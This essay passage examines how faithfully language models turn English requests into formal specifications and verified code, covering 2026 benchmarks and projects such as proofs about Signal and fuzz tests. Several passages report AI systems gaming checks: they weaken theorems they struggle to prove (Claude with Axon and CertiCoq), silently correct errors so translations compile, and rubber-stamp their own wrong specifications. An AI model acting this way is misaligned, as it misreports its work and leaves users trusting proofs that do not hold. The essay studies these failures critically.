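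Everyday objects are just as hard to specify. Smith asks what a contract for a refrigerator would have to include. The refrigerator should keep a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts, and so on. It should also not weigh more than a ton, or fling projectiles across the kitchen when someone opens the door. But a good refrigerator shouldn't fail the contract because a customer has put a running toaster inside it. Contracts between people work because the parties share enough common sense to fill in the rest. Smith wrote that computer programs had none. Language models can now fill in much of what a contract leaves out, and few would propose a refrigerator that weighs a ton. This improves their guesses but doesn't give anyone a complete list of the requirements those guesses should meet.

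In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argues that one can prove things about algorithms, because they are logical structures, but not about programs, because running a program is a physical process. He concludes that verification cannot, even in theory, provide a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform. The article drew many angry letters.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in five lines the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with some specification, and if the specification is trivially true, the proof takes a single step. This doesn't answer Fetzer's worry, since no one would want such a proof. In other replies, Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what creates signals in a computer, and Barwise similarly distinguishes a computer from a mathematical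 model of it. The theorem is about the model, and it applies to the computer to the extent that the model fits, as in any other branch of applied mathematics. Fetzer later insisted he had accepted this all along, so there is less disagreement than the letters suggest.

### CompCert and the older doubts

Any of these doubts that applies equally to CompCert is no reason to treat a translator from English differently. Fetzer's applies equally, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in any computer, whether its program came from CompCert or from a language model.

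The social objection has lost most of its force against CompCert. Rocq checks the 100,000 lines of proof, so nobody needs to read them, and other projects use and criticise the parts that people do need to read. In a way, CompCert's semantics of C has gone through the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible for verification. They also argued that a proof about one program would be useless for another, even if the two differed in only a single line. That can be true of a proof about a single program, but CompCert's proof is about the compiler, so it covers the compilation of both versions. They remarked, too, that more than half of a production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which nobody could verify. CompCert's proof also covers the compilation of that code, because it doesn't depend on whether an error message is a good one.

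The objection about moving from an informal description to a formal one applies to CompCert, whose developers worked from the C standard and the processor manuals. But everyone who uses the compiler shares those two transitions, whereas translating English into code consists entirely of such a transition.

Smith's objection draws the sharpest line between compiling a program and turning English into code. Smith exempts mathematics from it, at least roughly, because mathematics is already about models. A C program with a formal semantics is in nearly the same position, so CompCert never has to deal with what the program's variables stand for. A requirement, however, is about the zoo's visitors or the railway's employees. Barwise thought that models of computers and programs were in better shape than most models in applied mathematics. He calls modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece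 of cake" compared with modelling the people who will use a program and the place where it will run, because that model may have to include what the users believe, what they want and how well they can handle a mouse.

Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert, writes in a passage quoted by the blogger egdaylight that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. CompCert cannot fix unsafe requirements. If engineers had written the Thule system in C and compiled it with CompCert, the compiled program would have misidentified the moon as missiles exactly as the source program did, and CompCert would have been correct. But a translator given an English request for a system that warns of missile attacks would have had to make the system distinguish the moon from missiles.

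## How faithfully language models write formal specifications

Nobody can state a general theorem about turning English into code, but the translation doesn't have to happen in one step. A language model can first turn the request into a formal specification and then write code that provably meets it:

```
English request
   |    no proof
   v
formal specification
   |    proof that the code meets the specification
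   v
code
   |    proof that the compiler preserves semantics
   v
machine code
```

Tools such as Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, handle the middle proof. In both, a function's specification has a precondition, which describes the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the outputs it may return for them. If the code is in C, CompCert's theorem then extends the result to the machine code.

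The English request doesn't appear in either proof. A proof that a program sorts its input is just as valid if the user wanted a program that removes duplicates. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attaches formal specifications to 500 real programming tasks and checks them in many ways, but still states that no guarantee can link a specification to intent expressed in ordinary language. The remaining question is how often models write specifications that match the user's intent in practice.

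### Soundness and completeness

A specification can fail in two directions. Lahiri calls it sound if it rejects no correct program, and complete if it rejects every wrong one. With U again as the set of programs that would satisfy the user, and ⊨ for "meets":

```
sound:       p ∈ U     ⇒  p ⊨ Spec
complete:    p ⊨ Spec  ⇒  p ∈ U
```

A faithful specification is both sound and complete. If a specification is unsound, a correct program will fail verification, which is a nuisance, but somebody will probably investigate the failure. An incomplete specification is more dangerous because a wrong program can pass with a valid proof.

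Nobody can inspect U, so researchers estimate both properties from tests, each pairing an input with the output the user expects. The specification should accept every expected output. To estimate completeness, researchers alter the expected outputs and count how many altered outputs the specification rejects. Neither estimate requires a program, so people can check a specification before anyone writes the code.

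Lahiri's example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It has two conditions. If a number is in the result, it is in both lists, and the result contains no number twice. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the expected output is [2, 3]. The last column of this table shows a corrected version, in which a number is in the result if and only if it is in both lists:

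| Output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (expected) | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 3, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 5] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |

The first condition in GPT-4's specification restricts what may be in the result but doesn't require anything to be there, so a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. Expert reviewers had nevertheless rated the specification "strong". Across the collection, the automatic checks found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two with copying errors that they had missed.

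GPT-4's specification rejects two of these four altered outputs, so its completeness score is 50%. If every alteration had added a wrong number, the score would have been 100%. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the alterations resemble mistakes that programs really make. Soundness also depends on the tests. Some users would want [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] to give [2, 2], and both specifications are unsound under that requirement.

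### Vacuous truth

In logic, a statement of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. The rule "every visitor over 200 years old gets in free" is true at any zoo, whatever its prices, because no such visitor exists. Logicians call this vacuous truth. This matters for specifications because a function only has to satisfy its postcondition on inputs that satisfy its precondition. If no input does, every program meets the specification. Every program also meets it if the postcondition is true of every output.

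Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give a mathematical example. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. They changed the 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Leaving out the notation, Kimina's translation was:

```
for every natural number x,  if 3^x = 5  then  3^(x+2) = 51
```

No natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, because the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The statement is therefore true, since its condition is never met, and Lean will accept a proof of it even though the original step was wrong. Over the real numbers, x is about 1.46 and the statement is false. Kimina correctly used the real numbers when it translated the version with 45.

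A statement can also be trivially true without an impossible condition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." In words, with K as the compact set and f as a continuous function on it, they are:

```
A   if K is not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K
B   some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K
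C   if K is not empty, then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

Version A is the theorem that mathematicians mean. Version B is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no x. Version C only swaps "some x" and "every y", but it is true of any function, since choosing x = y always works. All three pass Lean's type checker. A prover would eventually stop without proving B, but it could prove A or C, and its success wouldn't show which of the two it had been given.

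The English sentence omits the condition that K must not be empty, so B is closer to its wording than A. But A is the faithful translation, and it includes this condition, which a mathematician would take for granted.

### Specifications for programs

A verifier accepts vacuous specifications, so the share of programs it accepts can be almost meaningless. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for 164 standard exercises, ten times each, using an earlier project's prompt. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had checked, for instance, that these programs terminate, but not that they return the right answer. The model was following the prompt, whose worked example had no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting the acceptance rate alone.

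They also built a system that rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't use a definition from a separately written specification. This rules out missing postconditions but not weak ones. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, a specification could count any result of at least zero as correct, and a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] would pass. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11% and 15% of the system's verified programs failed hidden tests.

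*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measures faithfulness more directly, by having agents write only the specification. Its 581 tasks came from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each task had about 230 tests, many of them difficult inputs that competitors had used to try to break each other's solutions. To run these tests on the agents' specifications, which were logical formulas, Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that turns such formulas into executable code. A specification counted as faithful only if it gave the right verdict on every test.

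Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Each agent had at most 75 minutes and $2.50 per task, so higher limits might have raised the scores.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the mistakes with a simpler task, finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that only requires the result to be the position of a 20 would also accept 3. Another might require each number to be larger than the one before, which would exclude this valid input. A third might omit the requirement that the list be sorted, and then a correct program that relies on the sorting would fail verification.

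Incomplete specifications accounted for a large share of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures. Its specifications accepted valid inputs and correct outputs on 76.6% of the tasks, but on only 57.8% did they also reject invalid inputs and incorrect outputs.

The same model could usually write a correct program even when its specification was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 such tasks in which each input had only one correct output, and the model solved 153 of them in Python. Part of the reason may be that models are trained on far more Python than Verus. A specification also has to accept every correct output and reject every incorrect one, while a program only has to produce one correct output for each input.

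*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the specifications in 7,081 model-written files that Verus had accepted. Only 104 had a precondition that was provably impossible or a postcondition that was provably always true. Far more often, a specification required something but not enough. For example, the specification for a function that returns the shortest of several lists required the result to have the right length but not to be one of the lists. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

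Wang and colleagues tested the specifications on concrete inputs and outputs, and 23.6% failed at least one case. They also compared each specification logically with a reference. Only 42.3% passed every check, but this figure is probably too low, because a specification failed the comparison whenever Verus couldn't prove it equivalent to the reference. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were also old by 2026. A more lasting result is that models with higher acceptance rates didn't reliably write better specifications. One of DeepSeek's models had an acceptance rate 24 percentage points higher than Llama's, but its specifications were no closer to the references.

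Competition problems define the required behavior precisely, but the 500 tasks used by Ma and colleagues are real requests from the cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. In one, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The formal specification for the fix requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounds and each side of the bounds to touch a point. Without the second requirement, bounds a thousand times too large would be acceptable.

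Ma and colleagues wrote the reference specifications with the help of agents that could see the correct fix and its tests. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the tasks unaided and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than unaided. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit in which other models looked for faults, and the usual fault was leaving part of the required behaviour unspecified.

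### Mistakes that disappear in translation

Kimina's change from real to natural numbers turned a false statement into a true one. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. They call the opposite, in which a true statement becomes false, error induction. Both are fairly easy to detect. For example, if a person knows that the English statement is false and Lean accepts a proof of its translation, the translation must be unfaithful.

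To measure how often models silently correct errors when translating mathematics into Lean, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had judged free of errors and had GPT-5.2 alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight models translated both versions, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute every translation. Four were small models trained specially for this kind of translation, and all four often corrected errors silently. On the three harder sets of problems, Goedel did so most often, though it was also the best of the four at translating correct steps. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards these models for producing statements that can be proved. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors much less often.

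A translator can score well on this test without being faithful. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1, even though these translations would lose almost all of the steps' content.

Checking that a translation compiles can lead a system to silently correct mistakes in the original. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged the translations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps to be unfaithful. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix before multiplying, which left the dimensions incompatible. The Lean version couldn't compile, so the system revised it until it did. This removed the slip, although the system's instructions were to preserve the student's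 meaning even when it was wrong.

A teacher can't use Lean to find students' mistakes if the translation into Lean removes them. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see a similar danger in program verification. An agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead of finding the bug, much as Axon's agent weakened theorems it had trouble proving.

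### Textbook theorems in Lean

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the effect of compiler feedback on the translation of 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean. GPT-5.2 translated each statement, then GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the translations that compiled. A translation passed if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of another system's translations, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

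In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the number that compiled and were rejected rose from 9 to 76. The full agent could also search Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and get a first draft from a specialised model. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled and 57.7% were acceptable. Human reviewers examined all 67 that compiled but were rejected, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors.

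One of these errors shows how a translation can follow the words closely and still be wrong. The textbook statement concerns a nonempty set of square matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. In ordinary mathematics, this implies that every member has an inverse, so the set must contain the identity matrix. Mathlib, however, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the Lean version, but it doesn't contain the identity. To find the error, a reader has to know how Mathlib defines an inverse.

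### Formal models of existing systems

When people want to prove something about existing code in a language that has no verifier, a language model may write a formal model of the code in Lean or in TLA+, a language for describing systems with many interacting parts. Any proof is then about the formal model. Tolmach and Klaus warn that the formal model may leave out something, such as an error path, and the proof would still go through. Using a formal model therefore adds another unproved link to the chain, between the formal model and the code.

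SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+* reports that researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of how Etcd implements Raft. Etcd is a widely used database, and Raft is a method for keeping several servers in agreement. The specification looked polished and passed the automatic checks, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little specific to Etcd.

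The researchers then built SysMoBench, a benchmark of eleven real systems. It checks whether a description is valid TLA+, runs, conforms to the system, and has the required safety properties. To test conformance, the researchers record the real system as it runs and split the recording into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. The TLA+ description should allow every step. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the required properties.

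For example, Claude Sonnet wrote a description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, that misstated how the servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. When a server changes its vote, the real code overwrites the old one, but Claude's description kept both, as textbook descriptions often do. Counting votes could then lead to a state that the real system never reaches. The description also didn't allow a server to process a message from a later round of voting. A real server first moves to that round and then processes the message.

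These scores are for models that had to write the description directly. According to SIGOPS, agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can explore the code themselves, are already much better at it. The team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and safety properties on all the current tasks, although the test can't detect a mistake in a part of the code that never ran during the recording. An unfaithful formal model can still be useful. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software libraries, which led to 16 sets of fixes. A developer can confirm such a bug in the real code, whereas a proof that there are no bugs applies to the real code only if the formal model is faithful.

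### Whether the errors shrink as models improve

Model-written specifications have improved along with the models. Lahiri describes an early study, from 2024, in which Endres and colleagues tested model-written postconditions on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, and GPT-4's were substantially sounder and more complete than GPT-3.5's.

The best recent evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave their 227 textbook statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had one attempt per statement and no tools. About 95% of the translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations. It had accepted 21% of its own one-attempt translations.

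Even 83% is probably too low. The judge rejected 54 of the new models' translations that compiled, but when Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections with the help of Lean, they found only four real errors. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, which in one case scored two essentially identical translations 10 and 2. When Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of review on translations that people had already labelled, it missed about one error in six. Opus was also partly reviewing its own work, nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. But these limitations are unlikely to explain the jump from 21% to 83%.

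The arithmetic of rare errors explains why the rejections became so unreliable. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of good translations and 10% of bad ones:

| | 300 bad out of 1,000 | 10 bad out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad translations rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Good translations rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |

As translators improve, more of the errors an unchanged judge reports will be false alarms, and it will still miss some real errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own Verus specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that Agarwal and colleagues' tests had shown to be wrong.

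The evidence for programs is less up to date. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so their figures probably understate what current models can do. When the text determines what the specification should be, as it does for most textbook theorems and competition problems, there is little reason to expect the errors to persist. For example, a better model is less likely to omit the word "first" from "first position". But when a bug report is vague, even a better model has to guess what the specification should be.

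### What to compare a specification with

Judging a specification unfaithful requires a standard to compare it with, and in all these experiments that standard came from somebody's reading of the English. Agarwal and colleagues used Codeforces' tests and its checks on competitors' outputs, which reflect the problem setters' understanding of their own problems. Ma and colleagues took the intent from the bug report and from the tests and fix that programmers had written for it. An ordinary request usually comes with no such material, so the only way to find out whether a specification matches the intent is to ask the user.

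Reference specifications can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues identified 61 of their 762 as suspicious and found probable defects in 36 of those. They repaired one by adding a missing guarantee, and 10 of the 11 model-written specifications that had failed comparison with the original were equivalent to the repaired version. *Ground False* examined the reference translations in six collections of formal mathematics and found that 4.8% to 60% were unfaithful, depending on the collection.

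Cornish and colleagues avoid reference translations by checking only whether true statements stay true and false ones stay false after translation. They still rely on experts to decide which of the original steps were correct, and their check can't detect a translation that is true but about something else.

Careful human readers do not always agree either. Pairs of human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time on the translations that Zhang and colleagues used to test their review. For example, reviewers disagreed about the translation of a textbook statement that a function is a homomorphism (it respects multiplication) and never sends two different inputs to the same output. The Lean version stated only the second property, because the function's type in Mathlib already guarantees the first. Two reviewers rejected the translation as incomplete, and the third accepted it.

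## When a checkable specification can be had

Reviewers can disagree about how to state a textbook sentence in Lean, but there is almost no room for disagreement about some properties. Hardly anyone wants a program to crash, whatever it is for, so a specification can rule out crashes without anyone asking the user. For some kinds of program, it can include much more without asking, and where it can't, there are ways to ask the user that take little effort.

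### Programs that don't crash

OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library's developers supply the fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass a string of bytes to part of the library. An input that crashes the program reveals a bug.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, turned 239 of these fuzz tests, from 123 libraries, into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what each theorem establishes about the compiled program:

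```
for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally
```

This rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. (An assertion is a condition that a developer writes into the code, and the program stops if it is false.) The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing would cover them all.

Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That program needed about six times as many lines of proof as all of CompCert.

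The developers had already chosen which functions should handle arbitrary bytes, and all 239 tests checked the same property, so nobody had to interpret an English request.

Some of the theorems were false at first because the libraries had bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some had gone undetected for years. So some of the proofs are presumably about repaired libraries rather than the versions people had installed.

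The theorems are about machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. If the compiler had introduced a crash, the proof would have failed. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives another advantage of working at this level: one model of the processor serves programs from every source language. But the trusted base still includes that model and a model of how Linux runs a program, and Keles considers it huge.

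A proof about machine code also covers only that machine code. These programs were compiled for RISC-V processors, and each runs in the model with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. Most computers have x86 or ARM processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The security company Zellic has proved how a complete 64-bit x86 program behaves as a Linux process. Leip (2026) believes this is the first published proof of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). A developer who changes one line and recompiles still needs a new proof, whereas CompCert's theorem already covers the compilation of the changed program.

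The larger limitation is that the theorem requires little of the library. An XML library that ignored its input and always reported an empty document would never crash and would satisfy the theorem.

### Logic bugs

A customer of an online shop opens order 1041, changes the number in the web address to 1042, and sees a stranger's name and purchases. The program looked up an order and displayed it correctly, without crashing or misusing memory. This is a bug only because the shop's orders are supposed to be private. The same code would be fine for a town council's planning applications, which are public.

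Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bug" for cases like this, in which software conflicts with the implicit rules for how it should work. An oracle is a procedure that decides whether a run has gone wrong. Building one for a fuzzer that looks for crashes takes almost no work, because a crash is easy to recognise in any program. Logic bugs have no general-purpose oracle, because the rules differ from one program to the next. The study tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

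A model can try to work out the rules a program should follow from what its developers wrote. For a 2025 workshop paper, Anthropic and its collaborators built an agent that read function names, input types and comments, inferred properties the code should have, and tested each property on many generated inputs. When a test fails, either the code or the inferred property is wrong. Somebody who knows the program may have to decide which, though this is seldom in doubt when the failure is a crash.

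Keles would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the properties proved. Readers could once assume that the theorem behind a verified compiler or kernel was worth proving, because the proof took years and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Now that a model can produce proofs in weeks, the effort behind a proof is no longer evidence that its theorem was worth proving.

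### Compressing and decompressing

Some kinds of program come with a property that is stronger than not crashing and still takes almost no interpretation. If someone compresses a file and then decompresses it, they want the original back. Lean-zip, a compression library that Claude wrote in Lean, comes with a proof of this. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem is one line:

```
∀ data   decompress(compress(data)) = data
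```

Suppose a toy compressor replaces each run of a repeated letter with a count and the letter, so that aaab becomes 3a1b and twelve a's become 12a. If the decompressor expects single-digit counts, it reads 12 as one copy of the character 2, and the original is lost. The theorem rules out this kind of bug. A tester who tried only short runs would miss it, but anyone attempting the proof would get stuck on it.

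The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. A library whose two functions return their input unchanged would satisfy it, and so would one that uses a format no other program can read. The theorem also covers only files that `compress` produced, and an attacker can send `decompress` something else.

A published standard can specify the format. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines it. That guarantee is stronger, but RFC 1950 is in English, so somebody first had to turn it into a formal specification. As with the C standard, much software depends on RFC 1950, and people can compare the formal version with decades of working implementations.

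Even the round trip involves a small decision about what the user wants. JPEG, a format for photographs, is designed to discard detail that people are unlikely to notice, and a programmer who asked for "image compression" might be happy with that.

### The Signal protocol

Security properties take far more than one line to specify. The Signal protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved several of its main guarantees for machine code compiled from libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, list four of them. Roughly, they are:

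- Handshake secrecy: when two people start a conversation, nobody else learns the key they agree on.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from someone really does.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation can become secure again as the two people exchange fresh keys.

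Each of these needs a precise definition of what an attacker can do. Cryptographers have worked on such definitions for decades, so whoever writes the specification can compare it with published ones and doesn't have to start from what one customer wants.

People guided an agent that wrote the specification in Lean, and other agents then looked for the proofs without human help. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it as a proof of the approved specification, so the provers could not get past a difficult theorem by weakening it, as Claude had tried to do with Axon and CertiCoq.

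The proofs came to about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which are the specifications and a formal semantics for the ARM processor's instructions. At 200 lines an hour, one person working full-time could read the trusted part in a little over three weeks. Reading the proofs would take about sixteen years, but the kernel checks them, so nobody has to. Three weeks is still a lot to ask of a reviewer, and 26,000 lines could easily contain a mistake. The processor semantics can at least be reused for other programs.

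The researchers also had a way to check whether the specification was too weak. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that they ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws that have since been repaired. The system identified the flaws and showed that those versions couldn't be verified. If the agents had proved the same theorems about a broken version, the theorems would have been missing something. Tests of completeness use altered outputs in the same way. The current code had no new flaws in the parts that the proof covers.

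The Signal proof covers only a small program built around libsignal's code for conversations between two people, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) says it leaves out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels such as running time. A phone app could therefore display messages under the wrong contact's name even if the protocol were perfectly secure. WhatsApp uses the protocol but has its own software, which the proof doesn't cover.

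### Languages for one kind of job

For Signal, people reviewed a specification written in a general mathematical language. If a program does only one kind of job, reviewers may be able to use a much smaller language with less to get wrong.

Lahiri describes a range of formal specifications, from single tests to languages in which a description is complete enough for software to generate the program from it. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which produces parsers for the data that computers send each other. Language models use an internet standard to write a description of its data format in a language called 3D. An existing tool then generates C code from that description, along with a proof that the code accepts exactly the data that fits the description and doesn't misuse memory.

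The format for UDP, one of the internet's simplest protocols, gives an idea of what such a description contains. In words, it is:

```
source port         2 bytes
destination port    2 bytes
length              2 bytes, at least 8
checksum            2 bytes
data                (length − 8) bytes
```

The length counts the eight bytes before the data as well as the data, so it can't be less than 8. A programmer who writes the parser by hand in C may forget to check this, and attackers look for such mistakes. Without the check, the parser would calculate that a packet with a length of 5 has −3 bytes of data.

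The step from the standard to the description still has no proof. 3DGen's developers tried the system on 20 internet formats, having it generate test packets from a candidate description and comparing the results with an independent check of which packets are valid. This comparison would expose a missing "at least 8". But if a model had swapped the first two lines, the description would accept the same packets as before, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. The parser would be provably correct for that description and would still swap the sender's port and the receiver's.

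Few users could check a 3D description. Astrogator, which Councilman and colleagues built for Ansible programs, has a specification language intended for people who can't program. The language resembles English and uses the concepts a user would, such as files and packages, but each specification, called a query, has a formal meaning. After the user reads and confirms the query, Astrogator runs the model's program symbolically, with unknowns in place of particular values, and checks whether the program does what the query requires.

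The mistakes it has to catch are easy to overlook. In one task, the program had to set an environment variable in a file that lists one name and value per line. To replace the value of `key`, it should look for a line that begins with `key=`. Some models' programs looked for a line that begins with `key`, so they could overwrite a different variable called `keys`. In another task, a correct program needed different package names, and sometimes a different installer, on two versions of Linux.

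Programs written in a small language are easier to check as well as to read. Many such languages can't express every possible computation, so Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will stop need not apply to them.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. How far a user can trust a verified program also depends on how often the model writes correct ones. If 50 out of 100 programs were correct, Astrogator would verify about 42 of them, along with up to 4 incorrect programs (the 8% it fails to identify). If only 10 were correct, it would verify about 8 of them and up to 7 incorrect programs. Such a checker is therefore much safer with a good model than with a poor one that keeps trying until a program passes.

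Councilman and colleagues also expect the query to be weaker than the user's intent. Every program the user would accept should satisfy it, but other programs may satisfy it too. When one model was asked to lock a user's password, its program edited the system's password file directly. This locked the account but also changed when the password would need resetting, which nobody had asked for. A query that checks only for the lock would accept this program.

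Restricted languages suit some kinds of software much better than others. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify an engine precisely, but for a seat they have only general guidelines, customer requests, and taste, and someone has to sit in it to find out whether it is comfortable. Keles thinks that one can prove some properties of software like user interfaces, but that such software has no single notion of correctness.

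### Asking about examples

TiCoder, another system that Lahiri describes, has the user judge particular outputs. A model generates several candidate programs for a request, and TiCoder looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then shows the user an input with a possible output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to indicate whether the output is right. TiCoder runs the candidates and discards those that conflict with the answer.

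Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The first question to the user might be whether [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user says yes. The second is whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, which rules out every program that keeps the repeated 2. The user didn't have to state a rule about repetition, or even to have thought of one before.

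Some questions narrow the choice of program more reliably than others. Of the five programs for removing duplicates from a list of numbers, three keep one copy of each number and two keep no copy of a repeated one. If TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4], a "yes" leaves those two and a "no" leaves the other three. Asking whether [4, 2, 3, 2, 1] should become [4, 3, 1] is riskier. A "yes" leaves only the program that removes every repeated number without sorting, but a "no" eliminates only that program. A series of k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k programs, so the twenty programs for a list of customers' names would need at least five questions in the worst case.

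TiCoder raised the 15 developers' rate of correct judgements from 40% to 84%. They also found the work less taxing with it, and most preferred having it. The sample was small and the exercises came from benchmarks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large projects, but doubling the rate of correct judgements is a lot to gain from approving a few examples. Developers can also rerun the approved examples whenever the code changes.

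An approved example is a formal specification for one input. It guarantees nothing about other inputs, although it makes some misreadings much less likely. TiCoder also detects an ambiguity only if the candidate programs differ on it. When Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file, all six copied it from the controller. Candidates from those models would all do the same, so the user would not be asked where the file comes from, and a user who wanted a copy within the remote computer would get the wrong program.

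### Translating back into English

Someone who can't read a formal specification may still be able to check an English translation of it. A model writes the translation, and the user or another model compares it with the original request.

Claimcheck does this for theorems in Dafny. One model describes the theorem without seeing the requirement, because it might otherwise repeat the requirement instead of describing the theorem. A second model then compares the description with the requirement.

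Clover, an earlier system also for Dafny, checks whether code, its formal specification, and an English description match one another, partly by having a model reconstruct one from another. On a collection of small, easy textbook programs, Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Agreement among the three doesn't show that any of them matches the user's intent, since all three may contain the same misreading.

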